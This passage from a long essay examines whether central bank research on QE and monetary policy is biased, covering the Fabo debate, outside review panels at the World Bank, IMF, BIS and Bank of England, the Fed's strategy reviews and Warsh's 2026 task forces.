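| MM estimator | 0.018 (0.66) | 0.064 (0.16) |

With all the controls added, the last output figure fell to zero. Weale and Wieladek concluded that they could no longer reject the hypothesis that central bankers and academics report the same effects.

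That is a weaker claim than saying they report the same effects. The median estimate of 0.062 has a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.18, which includes both zero and the original 0.164. With so few academic papers, the methods that limit outliers can't distinguish a large gap from none. Removing the two most extreme papers, as in the second row of the table, cut the output gap by more than a third, but the remaining gap was still significant.

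In one of those two papers, Balfoussia and Gibson studied cheap ECB loans to commercial banks, not bond purchases. They reported that a programme worth about 4 percent of GDP raised output by 5.7 percent. A reader interested in QE could reasonably leave this paper out. Fabo and colleagues had already dropped all such programmes in one check and reported similar results.

The finding on language held up, with a gap in tone at least as large under the new methods as under the old one. The result on promotions is less certain. Weale and Wieladek (2023) call it robust in a short version of their paper. In the longer version, which has the same title, a different way of resampling the data to judge significance raised the p-value from 0.018 to 0.098 for the peak effect and from 0.019 to 0.242 for the effect at the end of the period. Neither effect is significant at the 5% level under that method,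 so "robust" overstates the result.

### The 2023 reply

In March 2023 Fabo and colleagues thanked their critics and defended the outliers. They argued that extreme values deserve less weight if they are mistakes, but that someone who studies earthquakes would be foolish to play down the big ones. They then examined the papers with extreme values one by one.

The five papers that reported the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in respectable journals, and other researchers had cited them more than 200 times each on average. Central bankers had used papers like these to defend QE in public. In 2012 Ben Bernanke said that the first two rounds of purchases might have raised output by almost 3 percent and created more than 2 million jobs. His figures came from a Fed study that also reports the largest effect on prices in the sample, adjusted for the size of the programme. Huw Pill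 of the Bank of England drew on the model behind another outlier, a paper that other researchers had cited only eight times.

Influence is a poor test of accuracy, though. If central bankers like to quote papers favorable to QE, the most favorable papers will be the most influential, whether or not they are right. The ECB paper by Andrade and his colleagues, one of the outliers in the reply, appears in all four lists of the largest effects on prices. With the figure its authors confirmed, it would drop out of at least the list of largest peak effects.

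The reply is more convincing about who wrote the papers with the most extreme results. None of the ten papers with the largest peak effects on output was wholly academic, nor were any of the 17 with the largest peak effects on prices. About three-quarters of all the papers had a central bank author, so some of this pattern would be expected by chance. If every paper had reported both effects, a top ten with no wholly academic paper would occur by chance about one time in 20, and a top 17 with none about one time in 300.

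Fabo and colleagues also extended the median regression, which compares the middle of one group with the middle of the other, to other points in the distribution, such as the tenth and ninetieth percentiles. They compared the groups at 19 points for each of eight measures, and central bankers reported larger effects in 151 of the 152 comparisons. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the comparisons use the same few dozen papers and neighbouring points overlap heavily. They concede that most of the differences are not statistically significant. The larger and more statistically significant differences are near the top of the distribution.

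The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that the very large estimates of QE's effects come almost entirely from central banks, and neither can show that a typical central bank paper differs much from a typical academic one. A reader who picks up a random central bank paper on QE probably doesn't need to correct for much, but one who hears a governor cite a study has reason to remember that the largest estimates were the most likely to come from central banks.

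### When the outsiders are biased too

All of these methods measure the gap between two groups, not how far either group is from the truth. For example, suppose purchases worth 1 percent of GDP really raise output by 0.10 percent, but central bankers report 0.20 percent and academics report 0.14 percent. The measured gap is 0.06 percentage points, although central bankers overstate the effect by 0.10 points and academics by 0.04. The same gap would appear if central bankers were right and academics understated the effect by 0.06 points.

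The measured gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates shrinks further if some of the academics counted as outsiders are really insiders. Suppose a quarter of the academics overstate the effect by 0.10, as central bankers do, and the rest overstate it by 0.04 on average. The academic average is then too high by 0.055, and the measured gap falls to 0.045. If there were no outsiders left, the studies would appear to agree but would still overstate the effect by 0.10.

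Some of the 13 wholly academic papers in the QE sample were written by economists with central bank ties, which somewhat blurs the comparison. Gert Peersman, who wrote one of them, had held visiting posts at several central banks, and the ECB published his paper in its own series. Charles Goodhart, who had advised the Bank of England, co-wrote another. Wieladek co-wrote a third, and his work also appears on the central bank side of the comparison. White's count suggests that the problem would be worse in a purely American sample, since most of the academic articles he could classify had an author who had once held a Fed post.

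The gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates does not capture biases that both groups share, such as the one created by journals' preference for papers that find an effect. This shared bias may be large. *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests* summarises a study of ordinary interest-rate policy by Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, which pooled more than 146,000 estimates from 409 papers. Correcting for the preference for large results cut the estimated effects on output and prices by half or more. A review of such work, *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025), notes that the estimates cluster just past the threshold for significance, a typical sign that researchers adjusted their methods until their results were significant.

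If the same holds for QE, both groups in the Fabo study may have overstated its effects, and the difference between their estimates would be smaller than the overstatement they share.

*The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*, the full paper by Enzinger's team, cites the comparison, and so does *Monetary policy transmission*, the ECB's 2025 guide to the models that the euro area's central banks use. But nobody seems to have published a similar test of central bank authorship on another question. The 409 papers on interest rates would be an obvious sample to try, since they outnumber the QE papers by more than seven to one and should include far more than 13 by outsiders.

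## Panels of outsiders that judged central banks and their research

Comparing central bank papers with academic ones can show a gap between the two groups, but someone still has to read the papers to judge which are sound. Since the 1970s, several panels of outsiders have tried to judge either a central bank's policy or its research. The first panel appointed itself. Most of the later ones were invited by the institution they were judging, which gave them better evidence but weakened their claim to independence.

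### The Shadow Open Market Committee

In September 1973, with American inflation rising, a small group of academic and business economists met in New York to criticise the Fed in public. Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer, who had written a critical study of the Fed for Congress in 1964, founded the group with the monetary historian Anna Schwartz. They named it the Shadow Open Market Committee, after the Fed's Open Market Committee and the shadow cabinets of the British opposition. It had twelve members at first, the same number as vote on the Fed's committee, and met twice a year. According to the invitation to the first meeting, anti-inflation policies had failed "because they were poorly conceived", not because they were badly executed.

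The members wanted the Fed to bring down money growth gradually, following a rule that outsiders could check. Their views differed from those of most Fed officials and many academic macroeconomists, according to Poole, Rasche and Wheelock's history of the committee's early work.

*The 50 Year History of the SOMC* (Bordo and Levy, 2024) credits the Shadow Open Market Committee with influencing Congress and the Fed in the 1970s. Levy has been a member since 1983, so this is partly the committee's own account of its success. The Fed began announcing target ranges for money growth in 1975, after a resolution in Congress, but didn't change its operating methods to hit them until October 1979. The committee was only one of several groups and individuals calling for this. The committee has since moved away from strict monetarism and now argues for systematic rules aimed at low, stable inflation.

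The committee does well on the first and fourth of the five questions about independent scrutiny, because the Fed neither appoints its members nor controls what it publishes. Its funding is harder to trace. The Manhattan Institute's *Shadow Open Market Committee (SOMC)* page lists the committee among the think tank's projects but calls it an independent organisation. The committee does badly on access to evidence, because it has to rely largely on what the Fed releases.

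Milton Friedman charged that ambitious economists avoid criticising the Fed, which makes its critics' later jobs especially interesting. The Fed hired Poole and Rasche, as well as Charles Plosser, who was co-chair of the Shadow Open Market Committee before he became president of the Philadelphia Fed in 2006. Like them, Plosser was already an established professor. Economists also move from the Fed to the committee, which now includes three former Fed members.

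Another weakness of a committee whose founders shared one theory is that its members might have criticised the Fed in good years and bad. If so, the public would learn as little from their criticism as from constant praise by the Fed's own staff. The committee may also have lost some of its audience. American Banker's *The Shadow Open Market Committee steps into the light* describes the committee as little known outside a small circle of devoted readers, and quotes Levy's complaint that it "doesn't get the attention that it should".

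### The World Bank's research on aid

World Bank economists, like the Fed's, study their own employer's policies, though the Bank doesn't set interest rates. The Bank's chief economist asked for an outside evaluation of all its research from 1998 to 2005. Angus Deaton of Princeton chaired the panel, which also included Abhijit Banerjee of MIT, Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard and Nora Lustig of the United Nations Development Programme.

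The Bank had produced nearly 4,000 papers, books and databases in those years. The panel drew a random sample of 180 research projects, added some prominent reports, and sent them to about 25 specialists (Banerjee, Deaton and colleagues, 2006, *An Evaluation of World Bank Research, 1998*). A typical specialist read around thirty papers and books, scored them and wrote a detailed assessment. The panel also interviewed staff, former heads of research, and officials in borrowing countries. It gave little weight to citations because some of the work that the specialists criticised most was heavily cited.

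The readers admired much of the research, including surveys of how often teachers and doctors in poor countries miss work. They also found a lot of undistinguished research, but the panel worried more about a few famous papers that the Bank had used to promote its policies.

The best known was a 2000 paper by Craig Burnside and David Dollar, which argued that aid raises growth in countries with good policies. But growth also affects aid, since donors may give more to a country because its economy is doing badly. To separate the two effects, an economist needs something that changes how much aid a country gets but does not otherwise affect its growth. Burnside and Dollar used, among other things, population size, arms imports, and whether the country was Egypt. The panel thought it took "an unusually generous suspension of disbelief" to accept that these affected growth only through aid.

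The panel had a similar objection to "Growth is good for the poor", by Dollar and Aart Kraay. They estimated the incomes of the poorest fifth of a country partly by multiplying its average income by a measure of how equally people shared it. These measures were often very imprecise. Suppose average income rises from $1,000 to $2,000, and the estimated share going to the poorest fifth varies randomly around 6 percent. Their estimated average income will then rise from about $300 to about $600, whatever happened to their actual income. The panel could not tell how much of the published result came from this.

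Other economists at the Bank had reached different conclusions. William Easterly did not find that aid worked, even in countries with good policies, and Branko Milanovic was much less optimistic about growth and globalisation. The panel didn't think their evidence was any stronger, but it objected that the Bank had promoted one side and ignored the other, notably in documents for an aid conference in Monterrey.

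Fabo and colleagues looked for bias in the QE papers themselves, but at the World Bank a good part of the bias entered later, when managers chose which papers to quote. A central bank could publish a balanced set of studies and still mislead the public by quoting them selectively.

The Bretton Woods Project's *Knowledge Bank-rupted* (2007), an account by a group critical of the World Bank, quotes the panel's finding that researchers felt pressed "not to say things that go directly against the broad policy line". Researchers also said it was not unusual for someone to request an evaluation to prove that a programme worked.

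### Were the World Bank's judges independent?

Most of the specialists had worked for the World Bank as consultants, and the Bank's research managers helped the panel approach them. Banerjee and colleagues admitted this, but said it would have been nearly impossible to find competent readers who had never worked for the Bank. When they had to choose, they put competence ahead of avoiding conflicts of interest.

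The reviewers might have wanted more work from the Bank, so they had a reason to be kind. That makes their criticism that some of its most influential research was unreliable more believable, but it is also a reason to trust their praise less.

Two of the Bank's researchers, Vijayendra Rao and Michael Woolcock, raised a different objection, that the evaluators were all economists. Choosing evaluators with no ties to the Bank would not have solved this. Their objection resembles Lawrence White's complaint that Fed economists rarely consider alternatives to the Fed, except that here the whole profession might share the blind spot.

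The Bank's chief economist, François Bourguignon, defended the research by pointing out that the readers had rated 61 percent of the studies as higher quality and another 28 percent as average, according to a Voice of America report by Jill Moss. But these ratings don't address the panel's main complaint, which was about how the Bank had used a small number of prominent papers.

Banerjee and colleagues proposed funding research from an endowment, so that researchers would not have to keep lobbying managers for money. They also wanted outside referees for all research, and suggested printing signed reviews at the back of major policy reports. According to the Bretton Woods Project, the Bank warmly welcomed the idea of more money for research and did not comment on outside refereeing.

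The Bank's managers kept the power to stop a paper. Fourteen years after the evaluation, senior officials reportedly blocked the study of aid and offshore deposits. This is the kind of interference the panel had wanted to prevent, though one case can't show that the evaluation changed nothing.

The finding about selective quotation applies easily to central banks, but randomised trials, one of the panel's favourite remedies, do not. The World Bank can sometimes test a project by giving it to some villages and not others, chosen at random. A central bank can't give half the country a different interest rate, so it has fewer ways to settle an argument with its critics.

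### The IMF's standing evaluator

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. The office is supposed to be independent of the Fund's management and staff and to keep at arm's length from its board. The Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF’s Independent Evaluation Office* (2015) traces it to years of campaigning by outside groups and discussion on the board. Because the office is permanent, it can return to a subject, unlike a temporary panel that disbands after delivering its report.

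*Research at the IMF* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, evaluated the Fund's research up to 2008. Ruben Lamdany and Hali Edison led the team that prepared it. The report judged much of the research useful, but also found a widespread belief that the conclusions served the Fund's message. More than half of the staff surveyed felt pressure to align their conclusions with the Fund's positions.

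In an IMF press release (2011), the acting managing director called the report's assessment balanced and said he was encouraged by the finding that research was "widely read". The staff agreed to fill gaps in the Fund's research and listed work already under way on subjects such as controls on international capital flows. But they warned in the IMF's *Staff Response to the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2011) that coordinating research more closely could stifle individual efforts.

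A central agenda can keep teams from duplicating each other's work, but it also gives managers more control over what people study. According to *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2011), most IMF directors supported a medium-term agenda, and a few did not want the board involved in setting it. The Fund produced an implementation plan in 2012. It is much easier to check whether an institution has adopted an agenda than whether its economists now feel free to contradict it.

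### The house view at the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own, gives them a place to meet and does research for them. It was almost alone among official institutions in warning about the growth of debt before the 2008 crisis. In December 2015 its management commissioned a review of its research.

Charles Bean, by then a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, chaired the panel. The other members were Franklin Allen, a finance professor at Imperial College London, and José De Gregorio, a former governor of Chile's central bank. *Independent Review of BIS Research* (Allen, Bean and De Gregorio, 2016) describes about 40 meetings with staff and a survey answered by 146 current and former central bankers. Two BIS employees processed the answers in confidence, and the panel told respondents that management would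 not see individual replies.

The panel thought the research was good. In a standard ranking of economics institutions, the BIS came 45th out of more than 7,000, a position more typical of an institution with twice as many researchers. But eight of the 41 central bankers who wrote comments, and six of 22 academics, complained that the research leaned towards a house view, the position that management holds and expects its staff to know. If the central bankers who wrote nothing had no such complaint, the share complaining falls from about 20 percent of those who commented to 5 percent of those surveyed.

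The evidence from BIS staff was more worrying. They described implicit pressure to produce results that supported the house view, and said it could affect which projects they chose and how they carried them out. One told the panel that "the Annual Report is the theory on which our work is based". The BIS presents its own view of the world economy in that report, so this researcher was describing research that started from the bank's view, when the research should have informed that view.

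Part of the house view was that central banks should "lean against the wind", which means keeping interest rates higher than inflation alone would justify in order to restrain a credit boom. Suppose this lowers output by 0.5 percent now and reduces the chance of a later financial crisis by 2 percentage points. The policy is worthwhile if a crisis would lower output by 40 percent, because the expected benefit is then 0.8 percent of output, but not if a crisis would lower output by 10 percent, because the expected benefit is then only 0.2 percent.

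Other people made most of these calculations, although one would expect an institution that strongly favoured this policy to have made them early. They generally found that the policy's costs exceeded its benefits unless crises were extremely costly. The panel looked at a list of nine BIS projects on the subject and thought that one, and to some extent another, seemed mainly intended to overturn a critical paper by the economist Lars Svensson.

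A slant towards the house view does not necessarily favour what central banks are doing. The BIS was often more sceptical of low interest rates and QE than its members were, and some of them valued this. In survey answers that the BIS (2017) published, one present or former governor called it "the last bastion of monetary discipline". Another said its repeated calls for higher interest rates had not been helpful, coming from an institution that did not have to set them.

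### What changed at the BIS

The panel wanted management to choose the main questions and leave researchers free to reach their own answers. It suggested appointing someone to argue the opposite case at some meetings, including those that prepared the Annual Report. It also told managers to make clear that they valued work challenging the house view.

The BIS says that its board approved an action plan and that it had completed every action by the end of 2018. Philip Turner, a former senior BIS official, was less impressed. His book on monetary policy notes that after the panel reported, "the BIS's house view was maintained". William Allen (not the Franklin Allen who sat on the panel) reviewed the book in *The New Monetary Policy Revolution* (2022) and concluded that only new people at the top could change that view.

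Both accounts can be true. The BIS could have carried out its whole plan, including seminars and outside referees, and still kept its house view. Keeping that view doesn't prove that the reforms failed, since honest research might have supported it. A list of projects whose researchers expected to confirm the house view but published results against it would be better evidence.

### The Bank of England after the inflation surge

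The Bank of England first reviewed its research internally. In 2018 its board, the Court of Directors, gave the job to the Bank's evaluation office. The office's report (Bank of England, 2019) dealt largely with careers, data, and management. According to Central Banking's *BoE should improve governance around research, review finds*, the office found good evidence that investment since 2014 had helped, but wanted better governance of projects and staff.

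William Allen thought the terms of reference for the same office's favourable 2021 report on QE were too narrow for it to address any of the main issues. The five questions do not cover this way of controlling a judge. An institution can choose a capable person, open its files and publish the full report, yet still avoid an unwelcome verdict by leaving the main issues out of the terms of reference.

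Inflation then made the Bank's judgment a public issue. It had reached 6.1 percent in Britain by February 2022, before the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Allen names several economists, including Charles Goodhart, who had seen the surge coming while central banks were still calling it temporary. He adds that the Bank made a similar mistake in 1954 and 1955, when it employed just two economists, compared with hundreds by 2022. Allen blames a hierarchy in which being right when senior officials are badly wrong hurts a young economist's career.

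The Lords Economic Affairs Committee took up this argument in its November 2023 report, *Making an independent Bank of England work better*. It concluded that a lack of intellectual diversity had contributed to the Bank's errors on inflation and called for more challenge inside the Bank. The committee was far more independent of the Bank than any invited reviewer, but its conclusion was hard to prove because the Fed and the ECB had made much the same mistake. They might have shared the Bank's assumptions, or the surge in inflation might have been harder to predict than it looks in hindsight. The committee also could not make the Bank hire differently.

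### Bernanke's review of the Bank's forecasts

The Bank had already asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chairman, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that staff were working with out-of-date software and an over-complicated system full of makeshift repairs. He also found significant shortcomings in COMPASS, the Bank's main model of the economy.

He recommended modernising the software, giving staff more time to maintain the models, and either replacing COMPASS or thoroughly revising it. He also wanted the Bank to replace its fan charts, which show uncertainty as shaded bands around a central forecast, with alternative scenarios. One might show what would happen to inflation if energy prices rose by a third, and how interest rates would have to respond. Readers can learn more from scenarios than from shaded bands, because scenarios show what might make the forecast wrong.

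The Bank accepted all the recommendations, as noted in *Has the Bank of England Just Landed a Section 166?*, a letter published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. By 2025 the Bank was publishing alternative scenarios, and that November it began including a short statement from each member of the rate-setting committee in the minutes. Those statements went further than Bernanke had asked and make disagreement easier to see. Rebuilding the software and the models takes longer and is harder for outsiders to follow.

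This is a better record than that of the BIS or World Bank reviews, but Bernanke also asked for easier things, such as new software, which a bank can buy without admitting that its policy was wrong. He reviewed how the Bank made forecasts and did not examine whether its economists felt free to contradict their superiors. *The Bernanke Review of Bank of England Forecasting*, a commentary on his report, argues that the Bank still lacked a considered view, based on all the evidence, of the effects of its monetary policy. Forming one would have meant choosing between the studies of QE on which the Lords and the Bank had disagreed in 2021.

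### Is a former central banker an outsider?

The reviewers' positions varied a good deal.

| Judge | Who chose the judge | Main evidence | Ties to the institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow Open Market Committee | Its founders and members | Mostly what the Fed released | Some members later held Fed posts |
| World Bank panel | The Bank; its research managers helped approach readers | Sampled research and interviews | Most readers had been consultants there |
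| IMF evaluation office | The IMF, as a standing office | Research and the views of its users and staff | Part of the IMF, separate from management |
| BIS panel | BIS management | Internal documents, staff meetings and a survey | Two of three had helped run central banks, which own the BIS |
| Bernanke | The Bank of England | Internal forecasts and models | Had led another central bank |

Bernanke was an outsider to the Bank of England. He did not need a promotion there, and his reputation did not depend on its forecasts. He was also qualified to ask about details that a parliamentary committee might miss.

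On larger questions he was much closer to an insider. QE was part of his legacy at the Fed, so a finding that the Bank's purchases had done little would have reflected badly on him too. He also came from the academic and central banking world that produced the standard models. He was a sensible choice to review forecasting, but to review QE, or whether central bankers think too much alike, the Bank would have needed someone with less personal stake in the findings.

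## The Federal Reserve's reviews of its own strategy, 2019 to 2026

The Fed reviewed its strategy in-house in 2019–2020 and adopted a new one, then withdrew most of it after another in-house review in 2025. The Bank of England, which missed the same surge in inflation as the Fed, instead asked a former Fed chairman to find out what was wrong with its forecasting. In 2026 a new Fed chairman turned to outsiders he had chosen himself.

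### The 2019–2020 review

In November 2018 the Fed announced a review of its strategy, tools and communications. Richard Clarida, the vice chairman, led the work under Jerome Powell, who had become chairman that year. They worried mainly that inflation was too low. It had mostly stayed below 2 percent since the Fed adopted that target in 2012. Fed officials had also cut their estimate of the normal short-term interest rate from 4.25 to 2.5 percent, which meant they would have less room to lower rates in the next recession. They did not reconsider the 2 percent target.

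The Fed consulted more people than usual, holding more than a dozen public meetings, called Fed Listens, with unions, small businesses, retirees and community groups. Many of them said the strong job market was finally helping people in poor neighbourhoods. The Fed's staff wrote background papers, and the committee that sets interest rates discussed the review at five meetings in a row.

Academics presented their views at a conference at the Chicago Fed in June 2019. Janice Eberly, James Stock and Jonathan Wright assessed the existing strategy. Lars Svensson compared several alternatives and thought targeting average inflation had some advantages. Other papers covered the job market, bond purchases, financial stability, the global effects of American policy and the Fed's communications.

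Several of these authors had worked for central banks. Wright had been an economist at the Board, and Svensson had been a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank. Stephen Cecchetti, who co-wrote the paper on communications, had directed research at the New York Fed. Anil Kashyap, who co-wrote the one on financial stability, sat on a Bank of England policy committee. They were all qualified, but a conference like this was unlikely to challenge assumptions that central bankers and academic macroeconomists shared. The Fed had also asked mainly about low inflation and low interest rates, so most of the answers were about those.

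### The strategy of August 2020

Powell announced the result in August 2020. The Fed would now aim for inflation that averaged 2 percent over time. After a long period below 2 percent, it would try to keep inflation moderately above 2 percent for a while.

Suppose inflation has been 1.5 percent for four years. Under the old strategy, the Fed would have aimed for 2 percent from then on, so inflation over eight years would have averaged 1.75 percent. Under the new one, it could aim for about 2.5 percent for the next four years, which brings the average to 2. If businesses and households believe the Fed will do this, they should expect higher inflation while rates are stuck near zero. That makes borrowing cheaper after inflation, even though the Fed can't cut rates further.

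The strategy made up only for inflation below 2 percent. After four years at 3 percent, the Fed would aim for 2 percent, not 1. If four years at 1.5 percent and four at 2.5 were followed by four at 3 and four at 2, inflation over the 16 years would average 2.25 percent. The Fed also never said how many years it would average over, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was following its strategy.

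A second change was that the Fed would respond only to shortfalls of employment from its maximum level, whereas it had previously tried to limit deviations in either direction. A very low unemployment rate would therefore no longer be a reason to raise interest rates unless inflation also seemed likely to rise.

In September 2020 the Fed applied the strategy to interest rates, saying it expected to keep them near zero until employment had reached its maximum level and inflation had reached 2 percent and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, voted against this because he wanted the Fed to have more freedom to change rates.

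### The forecasts and what happened

Four times a year, Fed officials publish their forecasts for inflation and interest rates. This table gives the middle forecast for inflation in each year and for the Fed's interest rate at the end of 2022, all in percent.

| Date of forecast | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 | Interest rate, end of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
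| June 2021 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| December 2021 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| What happened | about 6 | about 6 | 4.4 |

The errors for 2022 are the more telling ones. By December 2021 officials knew that inflation was above 5 percent, yet they expected it to fall by half within a year while interest rates stayed below 1 percent. They thought most of the rise would go away without much help from them. The Fed first raised rates in March 2022, when consumer prices were 8.5 percent higher than a year earlier. That figure peaked at 9.1 percent in June. (The table uses the price index that the Fed targets, which usually shows slightly lower inflation.)

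Most professional forecasters outside the Fed also expected inflation of about 2 percent at the start of 2021. This makes it harder to blame the Fed's hierarchy for the mistake, though many of those forecasters had learned from the same models and followed the Fed's statements closely.

### Strategy, forecasts or shocks

Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn criticized the strategy in a 2023 Brookings paper. Eggertsson had been an economist at the New York Fed, and Kohn had been the Fed's vice chairman. They argued that the Fed had designed its strategy and its promise on interest rates for a world of low inflation, and that both slowed the Fed's response when inflation rose.

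The promise on jobs did the most damage. Inflation passed 2 percent in the spring of 2021. In December the Fed acknowledged this but still expected to hold rates near zero until employment had fully recovered. It also wanted to finish buying bonds before it raised rates, and it kept buying them until March 2022.

Powell denied that the new strategy had made the Fed wait. In a speech in May 2022, Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, emphasized the information the Fed had at the time. Job growth had looked weak in late summer 2021, but statisticians later revised the figures upward. Waller believed the Fed would have acted sooner with the revised figures. He also noted that market interest rates had started rising before the Fed acted, because investors expected it to act.

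The third explanation is that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine pushed up prices in ways no central bank could have prevented. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found in 2023 that rising energy and food prices, along with shortages of goods such as cars, accounted for most of the early surge. The tight job market mattered little at first but became more important later. Bernanke had an interest in the Fed's reputation, but their finding about the early surge gave little support to Blanchard's own warning in early 2021 that an overheated economy would cause inflation.

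The Fed's researchers also studied what caused the inflation. In 2022 Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed attributed about half of the rise in inflation to supply problems and about a third to demand. Another paper from the same bank estimated that government spending during the pandemic may have added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. That estimate was probably unwelcome to the administration, but neither paper singled out the Fed's own policy.

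Inflation peaked at 10.6 percent in the euro area and 11.1 percent in Britain, where central banks had not adopted the Fed's strategy. The strategy therefore can't have been the main cause of the surge, though it could have delayed the Fed's response. The Fed's promise had an escape clause allowing it to change course if new risks appeared, so the strategy did not force it to wait. Officials chose to wait because they expected inflation to fall, so their forecasts seem to have been the main reason for the delay. The promise made the error worse by giving them a reason not to act until they were sure.

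### Economists who warned early

Lawrence Summers, a Harvard professor and former Treasury secretary, warned in February 2021 that the new administration's spending plan could set off inflation "of a kind we have not seen in a generation". He argued that the economy was producing about $50 billion a month less than it could, and that the plan would add about $150 billion a month. Blanchard made a similar argument two weeks later. Both were then mostly criticising the government's budget, but in May Summers told a conference at the Atlanta Fed that the Fed's interest rate projections were encouraging complacency.

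In the autumn of 2020, Mickey Levy and Charles Plosser, both of the Shadow Open Market Committee, criticised the Fed's strategy for its vagueness and its one-sided treatment of employment. The St. Louis Fed later published their paper in its *Review*.

These cases show that economists could criticise the Fed in public, even on its own premises and in its own journal. They aren't evidence against Milton Friedman's charge about ambitious researchers, because Summers and Blanchard were among the best-known economists in the world, and Plosser had already retired as a Reserve Bank president. It is harder to find a young monetary economist who made the same argument that early.

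### The 2025 review

The Fed had promised to review its strategy about every five years, and the second review began in early 2025. Like the first, it included staff papers, public meetings and an academic conference, and the 2 percent target was again outside its scope. At the conference, held in Washington, Bernanke suggested that the Fed publish alternative scenarios with its forecasts, as he had advised the Bank of England to do.

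Powell announced the new strategy in August 2025. The Fed dropped its plan to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later, and went back to aiming for 2 percent regardless of past inflation. Powell said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant. The Fed also removed the word "shortfalls", although it still held that employment could sometimes run above its estimated maximum without causing inflation. And it no longer treated interest rates near zero as the central problem of monetary policy.

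The Fed withdrew its main innovation after five years, which an institution that only praised itself would not have done. But it did so more than three years after inflation had peaked, and it did not have to decide how much its strategy had contributed to the delay in raising rates. Powell was awkwardly placed to answer that question because he had led the Fed through both reviews and the inflation between them.

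### Warsh's five task forces

Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell in May 2026. He had been a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and had criticised the Fed for much of the time since. According to Mint's *Kevin Warsh wanted a ‘good family fight’ at the Fed*, he has argued for more than a decade that the Fed's forecasts encourage conformity and that its data are out of date by the time officials see them. He told lawmakers that so much needed re-examining because inflation had been above 2 percent for 63 months.

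Warsh announced five task forces on June 17, after his first policy meeting as chairman. He said he expected some early thoughts from them in the autumn and hoped most or all would finish by year-end, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). On July 9 the Federal Reserve (2026) named 15 outside leaders.

| Task force | Subject | Leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
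| Communications | How the Fed explains its deliberations and decisions | Peter Fisher, University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, former president of Brazil's central bank; Mervyn King, former governor of the Bank of England |
| Balance sheet policy | Costs and benefits of the Fed's present balance sheet | Karen Dynan, Harvard; Raghuram Rajan, University of Chicago and former governor of India's central bank; Jeremy Stein, Harvard and former Fed governor |
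| Data | Better and faster economic data | Raj Chetty, Harvard; Doug McMillon, former chief executive of Walmart; Kevin Murphy, University of Chicago |
| Productivity and jobs | Economic effects of AI and other new technologies | Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz; Charles Jones, Stanford, on leave at Anthropic; Asha Sharma, Microsoft |
| Inflation frameworks | How the Fed understands inflation and responds to it | Greg Mankiw, Harvard; Thomas Sargent, New York University; William White, C.D. Howe Institute and former adviser at the Bank for International Settlements |

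The Fed said the groups would "operate independently", with support from its staff, and produce "rigorous findings" for the committee that sets interest rates. The groups can recommend changes but can't make them. Reuters noted that the most important changes would probably need the approval of Warsh's colleagues, whose part in the reviews was unclear.

These reviewers are formally more independent than those in 2019 and 2025, when the Fed's own officials ran the reviews, but Fed staff help to assemble the evidence. The July announcement did not include a commitment to publish the reviewers' findings, though Warsh said at a central banking conference in Portugal that he hoped the results could be "a public good".

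At least eight of the 15 leaders have also worked for or advised a central bank or the Bank for International Settlements. Fisher once ran the New York Fed's trading desk, Dynan spent many years on the Board's staff, and Sargent belonged to the group at the Minneapolis Fed that attacked the models of the 1970s.

### Choosing the members and predicting the findings

Waller raised the main objection before Warsh had named anyone to the panels. At a dinner on June 16, he asked what the point was, according to several people familiar with the conversation cited by Mint. Waller said that if Warsh told him who would be on the panels, he could say what they would conclude. He also doubted that everyone had missed a brilliant idea. Waller had been a finalist for Warsh's job, but the objection is a good one whatever his motives, because if a panel's membership determines its conclusion, the committee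 learns only what the chairman already thought.

Mena and Buchwald (2026) write in *Fed Chairman Warsh names members of monetary policy task forces* that it is also unclear how Warsh chose the members. They found that several had professional contact with him at the Fed, in the White House or at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where he was a visiting fellow for 15 years. Andreessen has known him for 30 years and called his nomination "a fantastically good choice".

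The balance sheet panel is the best test of Waller's prediction, because Warsh is so well known for thinking that the Fed owns far too many bonds. In 2016, Stein and two colleagues argued that the Fed should keep a large balance sheet, because it gives investors a safe short-term asset that banks would otherwise create in riskier ways. Rajan has since argued that large bond purchases are hard to reverse, because they leave commercial banks dependent on the cash the Fed created. These arguments have different implications for the size of the balance sheet, and if Warsh had wanted only agreement, he could have appointed people more likely to agree with him.

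The membership fits this reading. Most of the leaders are prominent economists and business figures, not longtime critics of the Fed, according to AP's *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026). Fed watchers told AP that Warsh seemed to want to persuade his colleagues instead of imposing changes on them. James Bullard, who ran the St. Louis Fed until 2023, defended the panels on similar grounds, telling Mint that a leader builds support for change by asking credible outsiders to gather views and report back. Building support this way may be good management, but it is a different purpose from finding out whether the change is right.

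Warsh has also made changes without waiting for the panels. He has said little about how the Fed reads the economy or would respond to new shocks, although one of the panels covers communications. Jon Faust, who advised the last three Fed chairs, told Mint that this silence was more radical than several of the changes the panels might propose.

### The panel on AI and jobs

The productivity panel has drawn the most criticism. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Sharma is an executive at Microsoft, and Jones is on leave at the AI developer Anthropic. In their *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), senators objected that all three have direct financial ties to the AI industry.

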